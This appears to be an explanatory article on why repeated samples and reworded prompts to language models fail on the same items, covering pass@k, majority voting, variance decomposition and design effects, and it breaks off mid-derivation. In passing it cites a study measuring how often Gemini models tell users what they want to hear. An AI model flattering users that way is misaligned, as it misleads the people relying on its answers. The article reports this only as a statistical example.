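# Correlated failures across prompt variants: why similar prompts waste samples and how to measure the redundancy

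## Repeated sampling, reworded prompts and the assumption of independence

A large language model is a program that continues text. When given a question, task or request (an *item*, from here on), it writes an answer, which may differ each time it gets the same item. In repeated sampling, people give a model one item ten, a hundred or ten thousand times, sometimes in identical words and sometimes reworded, hoping that at least one answer will be right or that one of several checks will catch a dangerous text.

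Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how they fail. If each attempt has its own separate chance of going wrong, a handful will usually include a success. But if the attempts tend to fail on the same items, their failures are *correlated*, and the hundredth attempt mostly repeats the first. How much harm this does depends on the goal, because a sample that is wasted for one goal can still be useful for another.

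### How one prompt produces different outputs

A model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This random picking is called *sampling*, and one complete output is a *sample*. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different pick near the start can change the rest of the answer.

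A setting called *temperature*, written T, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Repeating the prompt should then give the same text.

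The best sampling temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt, and at 0.8 when only one of 100 attempts had to succeed. With 100 attempts, the added variety more than made up for the lower quality of each attempt.

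Users can no longer choose the temperature on some models. According to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores. Users who want different attempts from these models have to repeat the prompt or change it.

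A *prompt variant* is one wording of an item that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Here is one item in three variants, adapted from a school arithmetic problem:

- On a 60-mile ride, Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the two stops?
- A 60-mile route has a rest stop at mile 20 and another 15 miles short of the finish. Find the distance between them.
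- How many miles does Henry cover between his stops, if he makes one 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and the other with 15 miles left to go?

The correct answer is 25 each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, report how Google's PaLM model answered the original problem. Greedy decoding gave 40, because the model subtracted the first 20 miles but not the last 15. Two outputs sampled from the same prompt both reached 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. So the model could solve the problem even though its greedy output was wrong.

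### Four reasons to draw many samples

The most favourable case is a search for one correct answer by someone who can recognise it. That takes a *verifier*, a procedure that can tell whether an answer is correct, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a mathematical proof. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over items. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n samples per item, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then work out how often a random choice of k from the n would contain a correct sample:

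pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them contain no correct sample, so pass@5 for that item is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The estimate assumes that the n samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states this condition explicitly when it objects to evaluations that count the test cases within one submission as separate attempts.

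Most questions come without a verifier, but the system still has to return one answer. *Majority voting* returns the most common answer among the samples. As *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) points out, this is a plurality rule, and no answer needs more than half the votes. If ten samples give the answer 25 four times, 40 three times and three other answers once each, 25 wins. With only two samples, voting does no better than taking a single sample, since the two either agree or tie, whereas a second sample already helps when there is a verifier. The difference between pass@k and voting accuracy on the same samples is worth measuring. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of how well small models work out which person or place a name refers to, interprets this difference as how much a better selection method could gain, because it counts the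 cases where a correct answer was among the samples but voting did not select it.

Repeated sampling can also be applied to safety filters, which flag requests or outputs that look unsafe. A filter can make a *miss*, letting unsafe content through, or a *false alarm*, flagging something harmless. Running the check several times and blocking whatever any run flags should reduce misses but increase false alarms. Operators do not weigh the two errors equally. Anthropic describes the blocking safeguards on its most capable models as "intentionally broad", and a blocked request may go to another model instead, which partly protects the user from the effects of a false alarm. When several models vote on whether to accept a piece of work, as in code review, there is a similar trade-off between accepting bad work and rejecting good work. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds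 in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that the number of votes to require depends on how harmful each of these errors is and how correlated the models' errors are.

Finally, repeated sampling is used to estimate how often a model is wrong, where only the average matters. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, describes its approach in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It asks each of the 3,000 questions in its test of factual knowledge once, but attempts a set of 40 hard physics problems five times each and averages over all the repeats. Repeats provide more measurements from a small set of questions, but the number of attempts alone does not determine how much more precise the average becomes, because 200 attempts at 40 problems are not equivalent to one attempt at each of 200 problems.

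Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, insist on separating finding a correct answer, choosing an answer and estimating accuracy. The distinction matters because whether extra samples are wasted depends on their purpose. If the hundredth sample on a hard item is the first correct one, a verifier can identify it as correct, but in a vote it loses to the earlier wrong answers. In an estimate of the model's accuracy, it raises the figure for that item from 0% to 1%.

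### From code generation to routine use

Chen and colleagues made pass@k the standard measure for code generation in 2021, taking the idea from work that Kulal and colleagues had published two years earlier. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Much of the benefit of repeated sampling depended on the verifier used to choose among the samples. With 100 samples per problem, a fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% when the researchers used the test suites to choose, and 44.5% when they took the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability per token.

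In 2022 Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes a majority vote on their answers. Voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also tried varying the prompt instead of sampling. With LaMDA, another Google model, a single greedy answer was right 17.1% of the time. Voting over greedy answers to 40 prompts, each with the worked examples in a different order, raised this to 19.2%, while voting over 40 samples from one fixed prompt raised it to 27.7%. This is an early hint that changing a prompt need not diversify the answers much, though the question itself stayed the same and greedy decoding removed the variety that sampling would have added.

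In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, an open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. On competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Identifying the correct samples required an answer key, which a deployed system would not have. Over the same range, the best method of choosing an answer without the key improved from 40.50% to 41.41%.

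All these models are now obsolete, but the practice has become routine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 prompts that people find easy, running each prompt repeatedly and grouping closely related prompts in fours. The five best models scored 100% when one success was enough and averaged 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says the purpose is to find out whether a model can solve a task, and slight variations on it, every time.

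### What independence would promise

Let p be the probability that one sample is correct. The sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are *independent*, so that the failure of one leaves the chances of the others unchanged, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.2, ten samples all fail with probability 0.8^10, about 0.11, so they should contain a correct answer 89% of the time. Five samples should manage 67% and twenty 99%. Independence makes similarly generous promises for the other goals:

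| Goal | One sample | Several independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Find a correct answer with a verifier | Right 20% of the time | Ten samples include a right answer 89% of the time |
| Answer a yes-or-no question by vote | Wrong 20% of the time | Five votes return the wrong answer 6% of the time |
| Catch unsafe content, blocking if any check flags it | Misses 20% of it | Three checks together miss 0.8% of it |
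| Estimate an error rate that is really 20% | Reads either 0% or 100% | 100 samples give a standard error of 4 percentage points |

For one item and one fixed prompt, the pass@k calculation is sound, because every sample is a fresh random draw. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived it for a single problem and checked it against the outputs of a family of small open models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. (The value of p does have to be known. With 2 correct samples out of 10, putting 0.2 into the formula gives 67% for five attempts, against the 78% from Chen and colleagues' count. They warn that the shortcut is biased.)

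The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives the chance that at least one of k independent samples succeeds, overestimates the success rate when p is averaged over problems of different difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that a single Codex sample solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 0.36, from which the formula predicts that ten samples will solve 99% of such problems. Applying it to each problem separately gives nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%. Extra samples add little on the easy problem, which one sample usually solves, while the hard problem would need about 140 samples for an even chance.

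A failed sample is evidence that the problem is hard. On a problem picked at random from the three, the first sample succeeds 36% of the time. If it fails, the problem is probably one of the harder two, and the second sample succeeds only 12% of the time. The results are correlated across the set because both samples are attempts at the same problem, even though neither affects the other.

Bay and Yearick prove that the formula gives an upper limit on pass@k when p is the average success rate. For two or more samples, real performance reaches that limit only if every item is equally hard. The gap can be large. Brown and colleagues measured a 15.9% success rate on software faults. At that rate, five independent attempts would have fixed 58% of the faults, but five actual attempts fixed 30%, and 250 attempts fixed 56%.

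Majority voting can also fail to reduce error when runs are not independent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which has models predict how individual people would vote, proves that if each of K runs errs independently with probability at most δ, and δ is below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2K(1/2 − δ)²). This bound falls towards zero as K grows. In the paper's measurements, however, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84% to 90%. When all the runs agree, the majority vote is the same as the vote from any single run. For the group of voters whom the models represented worst, five runs produced an error statistically indistinguishable from that of one.

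Rewording the prompt may help, since a model's chance of success on an item can differ between variants. Whether it differs enough to matter depends on why the model fails on that item.

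## Why samples and reworded prompts fail on the same questions

Whether a sample is correct depends on the item, the wording of the prompt and the randomness of sampling. A simple statistical model treats these as three levels. Each item has many possible prompt variants, and each variant has its own probability, p, of producing a correct sample. Given p, samples from the same variant succeed or fail independently.

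Samples from one fixed prompt are independent, but across a whole benchmark they look correlated because all the samples from a prompt share the same value of p.

Each wording of an item has its own probability p that the model answers correctly. Rewording the item may raise or lower p a lot, or barely change it. Rewording therefore helps more when p varies mainly between wordings of the same item than when it varies mainly between items.

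Suppose a search with a verifier picks one wording of an item at random and draws k samples from it. The chance that all of them fail is the average of (1 − p)^k over the wordings. If the search picks a new wording at random for every sample, the chance is (1 − m)^k, where m is the average of p over the wordings. This is never larger than the first chance. Take an item with p = 0.4 under half of its wordings and p = 0 under the rest, so that m = 0.2. Two samples of one random wording both fail with probability 0.68, the average of 0.36 and 1. Two samples with separately chosen wordings both fail with probability 0.64. The advantage disappears only if every wording has the same p.

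This assumes that nobody knows which wordings are good. Someone who has found a wording with p = 0.4 should keep using it, since ten samples from it all fail only 0.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for ten wordings picked at random.

### Two benchmarks with the same score

Two imaginary benchmarks show why it matters whether success depends on the wording or the item. In case A, the model solves every item 40% of the time under half of its wordings and never under the rest. In case B, the model solves half of the items 40% of the time under all wordings and never solves the other half.

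| | Case A: the wording matters | Case B: the item matters |
|---|---|---|
| One sample is correct | 20% | 20% |
| Ten samples of one random wording all fail | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| Ten different random wordings all fail | 0.107 | 0.503 |

In both cases, half of all prompts have p = 0.4 and half have p = 0, so one sample is correct 20% of the time. Drawing ten samples from a single prompt also gives the same result in both cases. All ten are certain to fail if the prompt has p = 0, and they fail with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.006, if it has p = 0.4, so the overall probability that all ten fail is 0.503.

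Changing the wording for each sample makes a large difference in case A. Each new wording has an even chance of being a good one, so each sample succeeds with probability 0.2, and all ten fail with probability 0.8^10, or 0.107. In case B, the new wordings have the same p as the old one, so the probability that all ten fail stays at 0.503. With fifty wordings, the search would solve nearly every item in case A but could never solve more than half in case B.

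The cases also call for different responses to repeated failure. Suppose ten samples of one wording have all failed. In case A, the wording is almost certainly bad, and a sample from a new wording will succeed 20% of the time. In case B, the item is almost certainly impossible for the model, and a sample from a new wording will succeed only about 0.2% of the time.

A benchmark that uses one wording per item cannot distinguish the two cases, however many samples it draws. That takes at least two wordings of the same item. In case A, samples from two different wordings both succeed on 4% of items, as they would if they were independent. In case B they both succeed on 8%. (The cross-prompt correlation expresses this difference on a standard scale.)

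Real benchmarks are mixtures of the two. The nearer they are to case B, the less anyone gains from rewording.

### Why a model might fail under every wording

The model may lack the knowledge or ability the item requires. If it never learned a date, rewording the question will not supply it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, probably contains items like this. More than half of its counting items were missed by every model in the comparison, even though the models had different developers and designs. The paper argues that failures shared so widely are stronger evidence of a common limit than errors confined to one model. These shared failures are only indirect evidence about wording, though, because they do not show how a model would answer a reworded question.

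Another possibility is a shared misconception, where a model has the necessary ability but makes the same mistake each time. The most detailed evidence comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, excluding problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative. They read about 650 programs that passed some tests and failed others, to find out what went wrong in each.

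One problem required a program to work out which values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of the grid, and ignored how the values were laid out. On another problem, many programs ran through a long loop where a direct calculation would have worked, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Faults also clustered by model. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that timed out in this way, and the strongest models never made the mistake.

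In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programs written separately by different people also often failed on the same inputs. This was partly because the programmers interpreted an ambiguous specification the same way and had similar design habits. Nogueira and colleagues took their approach from this experiment.

Different models can also share a bias. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on tasks from published psychology experiments, and finds that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to do well and badly on the same experiments. Where they do badly, their judgements are more confident and less spread out than people's. The paper attributes this to shared limits in how the models generalise, and concludes that switching to another developer's model is unlikely to close the gap with people. Such a bias could also survive rewording, but the paper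 did not compare different wordings.

Another cause may be post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a program that continues text into an assistant. Post-training may concentrate the model's probability on one favoured answer. If a correct answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, 100 samples will almost certainly include it, but if post-training cuts that chance to 0.1%, they will include it less than 10% of the time.

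The evidence for this explanation is the weakest. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples per prompt. Google's Gemma 3 27B repeated particular phrases in 64% of its outputs. They also cite earlier work suggesting that heavily trained assistants may produce more consistent but less varied text than models without that training. But they did not compare the same model before and after post-training. In their results, 99.5% of the ideas from OpenAI's GPT 5.1 were unique, so if post-training narrows output, it does so more in some models than in others.

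A model whose samples vary little can also give the same answer when a question is reworded. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models stand in for human survey respondents. Eight of nine models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of questions about values, while people did so about 85% of the time. These questions have no correct answers, and the result does not show that post-training was responsible. Some models are more sensitive to the layout of a question. In the same benchmark, reversing the answer options on a question about interest in politics changed the share choosing one of them by 10.6 percentage points for a Mistral model, but by half a point or less for three others.

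The explanations can overlap. A model that does not know an answer may fall back on a common misconception, and post-training may make it give that wrong answer nearly every time. The three explanations are hard to tell apart by looking only at the failures.

### How much depends on the wording

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much failure depends on the question and how much on its wording. They took eight existing benchmarks and altered the prompts without changing the correct answers. They introduced typos and extra spaces, and split or merged words. They also padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, added a persona or an emotional phrase, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase questions. To check that the questions were still answerable, they had a language model judge 2,400 of the word-level alterations, which were the most likely to make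 a question unanswerable. It judged that five had lost essential information, and on a smaller set it agreed with human experts 94% of the time.

They score each outcome as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and split the variance of these scores for each model into two parts:

total variance = variance between the items' average scores + average variance within an item

Within-item variance is large when a model gets one version of a question right and another wrong. It made up about half of the total variance in most open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and more than a quarter in the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Larger open models were no more consistent across wordings than smaller ones. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science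 questions. On four other benchmarks, it accounted for less variance than item difficulty did.

These figures are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once. A single run cannot show whether a model failed because of the wording or because of an unlucky sample, and their method attributes both to the wording. In both imaginary benchmarks, for example, the variance of one outcome is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Sampling noise accounts for 0.12 of this, and the other 0.04 comes from the wordings in case A and from the items in case B. With one run per variant, the method would attribute 100% of the variance to wording in case A and 75% in case B, even though wording has no effect in case B.

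The overestimate should be smaller when a model's output hardly varies between runs. That is probably true of Claude Opus 4.5, which was run at a temperature of zero.

The creative-task study used 100 samples per prompt, enough to separate sampling noise from the effect of the prompt. Leaving aside differences between the models' averages, sampling noise accounted for about 18% of the variance in how original the ideas were and about 69% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced. With one sample per prompt, most of that 69% would have looked like an effect of the prompt.

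*Measured or Real?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to *Brittlebench* by a different method. It tested models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. For each model, it estimated how reliably a single configuration shows which questions are hard, on a scale from 0 to 1. This reliability was never above 0.65, but averaging all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. So some questions are consistently harder than others, but a single prompt measures their difficulty imprecisely. Rewording alone would probably cause less imprecision, since the configurations also differed in other ways.

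### Why other measurements find a much smaller effect

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that terms involving the prompt explained 2.7% of the variance on MMLU. Differences between questions explained about 80%, and differences between models explained most of the rest. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The prompt's share rose to 6.1% under an analysis better suited to right-or-wrong outcomes. These results seem to contradict those of Romanou and colleagues, who attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU and other benchmarks to wording.

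Part of the explanation is that Messing and *Brittlebench* changed the prompts in different ways. Messing used mild rewordings and required every variant to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. *Brittlebench* included severely damaged prompts. Its standard typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error, and its padding put five extra characters at each end of the prompt. These changes count as prompt variants because they leave the correct answer the same, but few people would choose them to check an answer.

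The two figures also describe different quantities. Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single outcomes, while Messing divides up the variance of a score averaged over 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Averaging over wordings shrinks the part of the variance that comes from wording.

Suppose that half of the variance in single outcomes comes from the questions and half from wordings that affect each question differently. Averaging over four wordings of each question divides the wording variance by four but leaves the question variance unchanged, so the share due to wording falls from 50% to 20%. If half of the apparent wording variance was really sampling noise, as it may be when each wording runs only once, repeated runs remove nearly all of that noise and the wording share falls further, to about 11%. Adding more questions reduces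 both parts by the same factor, so the shares do not change.

The two analyses also classify effects differently. If a wording causes one model to fail on one question, *Brittlebench* counts this as an effect of wording. Messing's breakdown has separate terms for how wordings interact with questions and with models, but none for all three together, so an effect this specific goes into the residual error. That effect is the one that matters when deciding whether to reword a prompt for one model. The 2.7% therefore shows that a few mild rewordings contribute little to the uncertainty of an average score, but rewording could still help find a correct answer.

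The type of alteration also matters a lot within *Brittlebench*. For each type, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
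| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did much less harm than typos for every model except GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to paraphrases, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in more standard language.

A paraphrase can change which questions fail without changing average accuracy, for example by fixing ten questions and breaking ten others. The small drops therefore don't show that the same questions keep failing. In case A, average accuracy could be 20% for every set of wordings even though rewording eventually fixes nearly every item. The relevant measure is how often individual items change from wrong to right.

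Variance shares have the opposite weakness, because they count successes that turn into failures as well as failures that turn into successes. Suppose typos make a model fail some items it solves as originally written, but never help it solve new ones. Wording would account for part of the variance, but a search over misspelled versions would solve no items that the original prompt could not. The large drops from typos suggest that much of the wording effect in *Brittlebench* consists of such lost successes, and that its variance shares overstate what a search could gain from rewording.

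Reasoning more before answering only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to typos and similar changes to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 2.8 when it didn't.

Some apparent effects of wording come from the scoring. Messing tried a fifth MMLU prompt without the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. Including it and scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance attributed to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%. An error that lowers the score on all questions does not average out as the number of questions grows, so one badly matched prompt can account for most of the variance.

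Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found the same problem in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit of small open models with one to eight billion parameters. One of their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, but the scoring program checked only the first character of the output, so accuracy on a set of science questions appeared to fall by 72% to 88%. Rescoring the same outputs with a program that searched for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss on average. Making the models add a single letter after their reasoning recovered all of it.

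Even without that prompt, the audit found that the gap between the best and worst of four prompts ranged from 0.8 percentage points, for one model on a test of logical inference, to 91.6 points, for another on classifying film reviews. Model size did not reliably predict the gap. Two of the prompts added worked examples or changed how the task was framed, so the gaps don't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. Still, because they vary so much, it is unwise to assume that the effect of wording measured on one model or task applies to another.

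### Changing the prompt or changing the model

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt makes generated code fail on different inputs. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, programming language and prompt. The three prompts were a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the remaining programs failed the same additional tests.

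If two programs fail independently, the expected number of shared failures is the product of their failure counts divided by the number of tests. For example, a program that fails three of ten tests and another that fails four should share 1.2 failures on average. The study measures how many standard deviations the actual overlap is from this figure. On ordinary inputs, the average overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above what independence predicts, and 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On extreme inputs, such as the largest sizes a problem allowed, the overlap rose to 3.39 standard deviations above.

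Using two different prompts instead of the same one reduced the overlap by only 0.03, compared with 0.36 for using two different models. The effect of changing the programming language fell between the two. Even asking for an unconventional solution, which should have led the models away from their usual approach, made almost no difference.

Some of the overlap comes from test difficulty rather than shared reasoning, since even independently written programs tend to fail the harder tests. Separating extreme inputs from ordinary ones removes only part of this effect. Test difficulty does not explain why changing the prompt did so little, because programs from the same prompt and programs from different prompts faced the same tests.

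The researchers also worked out what the overlap costs when several programs vote on each output. Voting among five programs raised the chance of passing every test from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

| Five programs drawn from | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| One model | 24% |
| Different models | 44% |
| One prompt | 42% |
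| Different prompts | 44% |

The figure for programs from one prompt is much higher than the figure for one model because those programs could come from different models. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone, while the strongest pair reached 0.97, so combining models did not guarantee a better result than using the best one. The twelve models did not include the largest of their time. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but samples from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

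These results resemble case B, but the three prompts differed only in how they told the model to work, and the description of the problem stayed the same. If a model misreads a sentence in that description, it may do so under all three prompts. Paraphrasing the sentence might help where an instruction to be creative does not.

Prompts had a much larger effect in the creative-task study, where they explained 36% of the variance in originality, nearly as much as the choice of model (41%). But some of the prompts included instructions to adopt a creative persona or avoid generic ideas, which amount to requests for originality. None requested more ideas, and prompts explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. All ten prompts were also about the same object, so the study cannot compare the effect of wording with the effect of differences between items. It does show that prompts can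 have a large effect when they change the goal of the task, which rewording alone does not do.

On easy questions, the best current models show a different pattern from both the code study and case B. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* derive from questions that at least one model got wrong at least once in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models answer 96% to 98% of these prompts correctly on one try, but an average of 86% when every attempt must succeed.

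That fall does not require the failures to be correlated. Four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed 89% of the time, which is close to what the exam found. If the errors had been concentrated on a few families of questions that the models always got wrong, as in case B, the score for getting everything right would have stayed near 97%, and so would the score for getting at least one attempt right. Instead, the latter was 100%. The remaining errors of these models were therefore scattered, and no family was out of their reach. (The prompts in a family are closely related tasks and need not be exact rewordings of each other, so the comparison with case B is approximate.)

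Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text. The best models could still sometimes get them right, unlike the counting items in *HumanSightBench* that every model failed. Someone with a verifier could handle such scattered errors by trying again, but that wouldn't help someone who needs every answer to be right the first time.

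## The effective number of samples

Artificial Analysis's 200 attempts at 40 physics problems estimate a model's average accuracy less precisely than single attempts at 200 different problems would. The *effective number of samples* is the number of independent samples that would estimate an average as precisely as a given set of correlated samples does.

It depends on the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), which is the general statistical name for the correlation between two measurements of the same item. Here the measurements are two samples, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If p is the model's chance of success on an item and m is the average of p over all items, then

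ρ = (variance of p between items) / (m(1 − m))

ρ is 0 when every item is equally hard, and 1 when the model always solves some items and never solves the others. In case B above, the variance of p between items is 0.04 and m(1 − m) is 0.16, so ρ is 0.25.

### The variance of a sum

Suppose a model answers one randomly chosen item n times. Each score has variance σ² = m(1 − m). The variance of their sum is the sum of these n variances plus the covariance of every pair. Each pair has covariance ρσ², and there are n(n − 1) pairs if both orders count, so

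variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For independent samples the variance would be nσ². The factor in brackets, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of samples by it gives the effective number:

effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, two samples of an item are worth 1.33 independent ones, five are worth 1.67, and a hundred are worth 1.98. With that correlation, the 200 physics attempts would be worth about 67 single attempts at different problems (40 × 1.67).

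The effective number of samples never exceeds 1/ρ, however many are drawn. Unlimited sampling on one item would reveal the model's exact chance of success on that item, but this is only limited evidence about its average over other items. Bay and Yearick show that (1 − ρ)/ρ samples are enough to get halfway to the limit. At ρ = 0.1, for example, nine samples are worth five independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than ten. The tenth sample adds about a quarter of an independent sample, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth.

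The calculation comes from survey sampling. Interviewing several people in each village saves travel, but neighbours often resemble each other, so the interviews carry less information than the same number spread across the country. The UN Statistics Division credits the statistician Leslie Kish with coining the term "design effect" in 1965, and notes that each estimate from a survey has its own design effect. Kish, Groves and Krotki calculated design effects for 30 to 40 variables in each of eight surveys in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975). They preferred to apply ρ from one survey to another, rather than the design effect, because the design effect also depends on how many people each cluster contains. Maurice Kendall, who wrote the foreword, expected ρ to lie between 0 and 0.2 in practice, but it is often much higher for repeated samples from language models.

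Even a correlation within Kendall's range matters when each prompt has many responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and at first analysed them as independent. The correlation was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15. The responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

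Lynn and Gabler note that Kish's formula assumes every cluster has the same number of observations. The derivation above also weights every sample equally, which may not be best when some samples are more alike than others. In *Effective Sample Size*, Leinster gives the example of estimating average body weight from three men, two of whom are brothers. A plain average gives the brothers' family too much influence, and counting the brothers as one person gives the third man too much, so the best weights lie in between. The same applies when an item has two samples from one wording and one from another.

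### Estimating the correlation from a log

A log that records how many samples were correct on each item is enough to estimate ρ. Suppose there are M items with n samples each. Let f be the fraction of correct samples on an item, and let f̄ be the average of f over the items. The usual estimator compares two quantities:

B = n × (sum of (f − f̄)² over the items) / (M − 1)

W = n × (sum of f(1 − f) over the items) / (M(n − 1))

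estimated ρ = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W)

W measures how much samples of the same item differ. B measures how much the items differ, but sampling noise also increases it, so the formula subtracts W. Suppose we sample a model ten times on each of five items, and it gets 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0 correct. Then B is 1.7, W is 0.127 and the estimated ρ is 0.55, so ten samples of an item are equivalent to about 1.7 independent samples.

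Five items are far too few for a reliable estimate of ρ. Medical researchers face the same problem in trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment, and *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that the estimate is often very imprecise when there are few clusters. Bay and Yearick calculate the estimate's uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole items at random from the log, with replacement, and re-estimating ρ each time. Drawing individual samples instead would break up the groups whose similarity ρ measures. For right-or-wrong outcomes, ρ also depends on the average success rate, so a value from a hard benchmark may not hold on an easy one.

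The estimator becomes unreliable when nearly all samples are correct or nearly all are wrong, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on how the few exceptions are distributed across items. Suppose 995 of 1,000 samples are correct, with ten samples for each of 100 items. If the five failures fall on five different items, the estimated ρ is slightly below zero. If they all fall on one item, it is 0.44. Bay and Yearick recommend replacing a negative estimate with zero. But ρ = 0 would mean that ten samples of an item provide as much information as ten independent samples, and five failures are too little evidence to conclude that.

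If the model solves some items on every repeat and the rest on none, W is zero and the estimated ρ is exactly 1, so the repeats added nothing to the estimate of average accuracy. The unsolved items are not necessarily impossible, because a model with a 1% chance of solving an item fails ten times in a row about 90% of the time.

### Adding reworded prompts

Sampling from reworded prompts involves two correlations. The *same-prompt correlation*, ρ_same, is the correlation across items between two samples from the same prompt. The *cross-prompt correlation*, ρ_cross, is the correlation across items between two samples from different variants of the same item. If the variants are random wordings, ρ_cross cannot exceed ρ_same, because samples from the same prompt share both the item and the wording.

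Suppose each item has V variants with R samples each. Every sample then shares its prompt with R − 1 others, and shares only its item with another R(V − 1). Adding up the correlations as before gives

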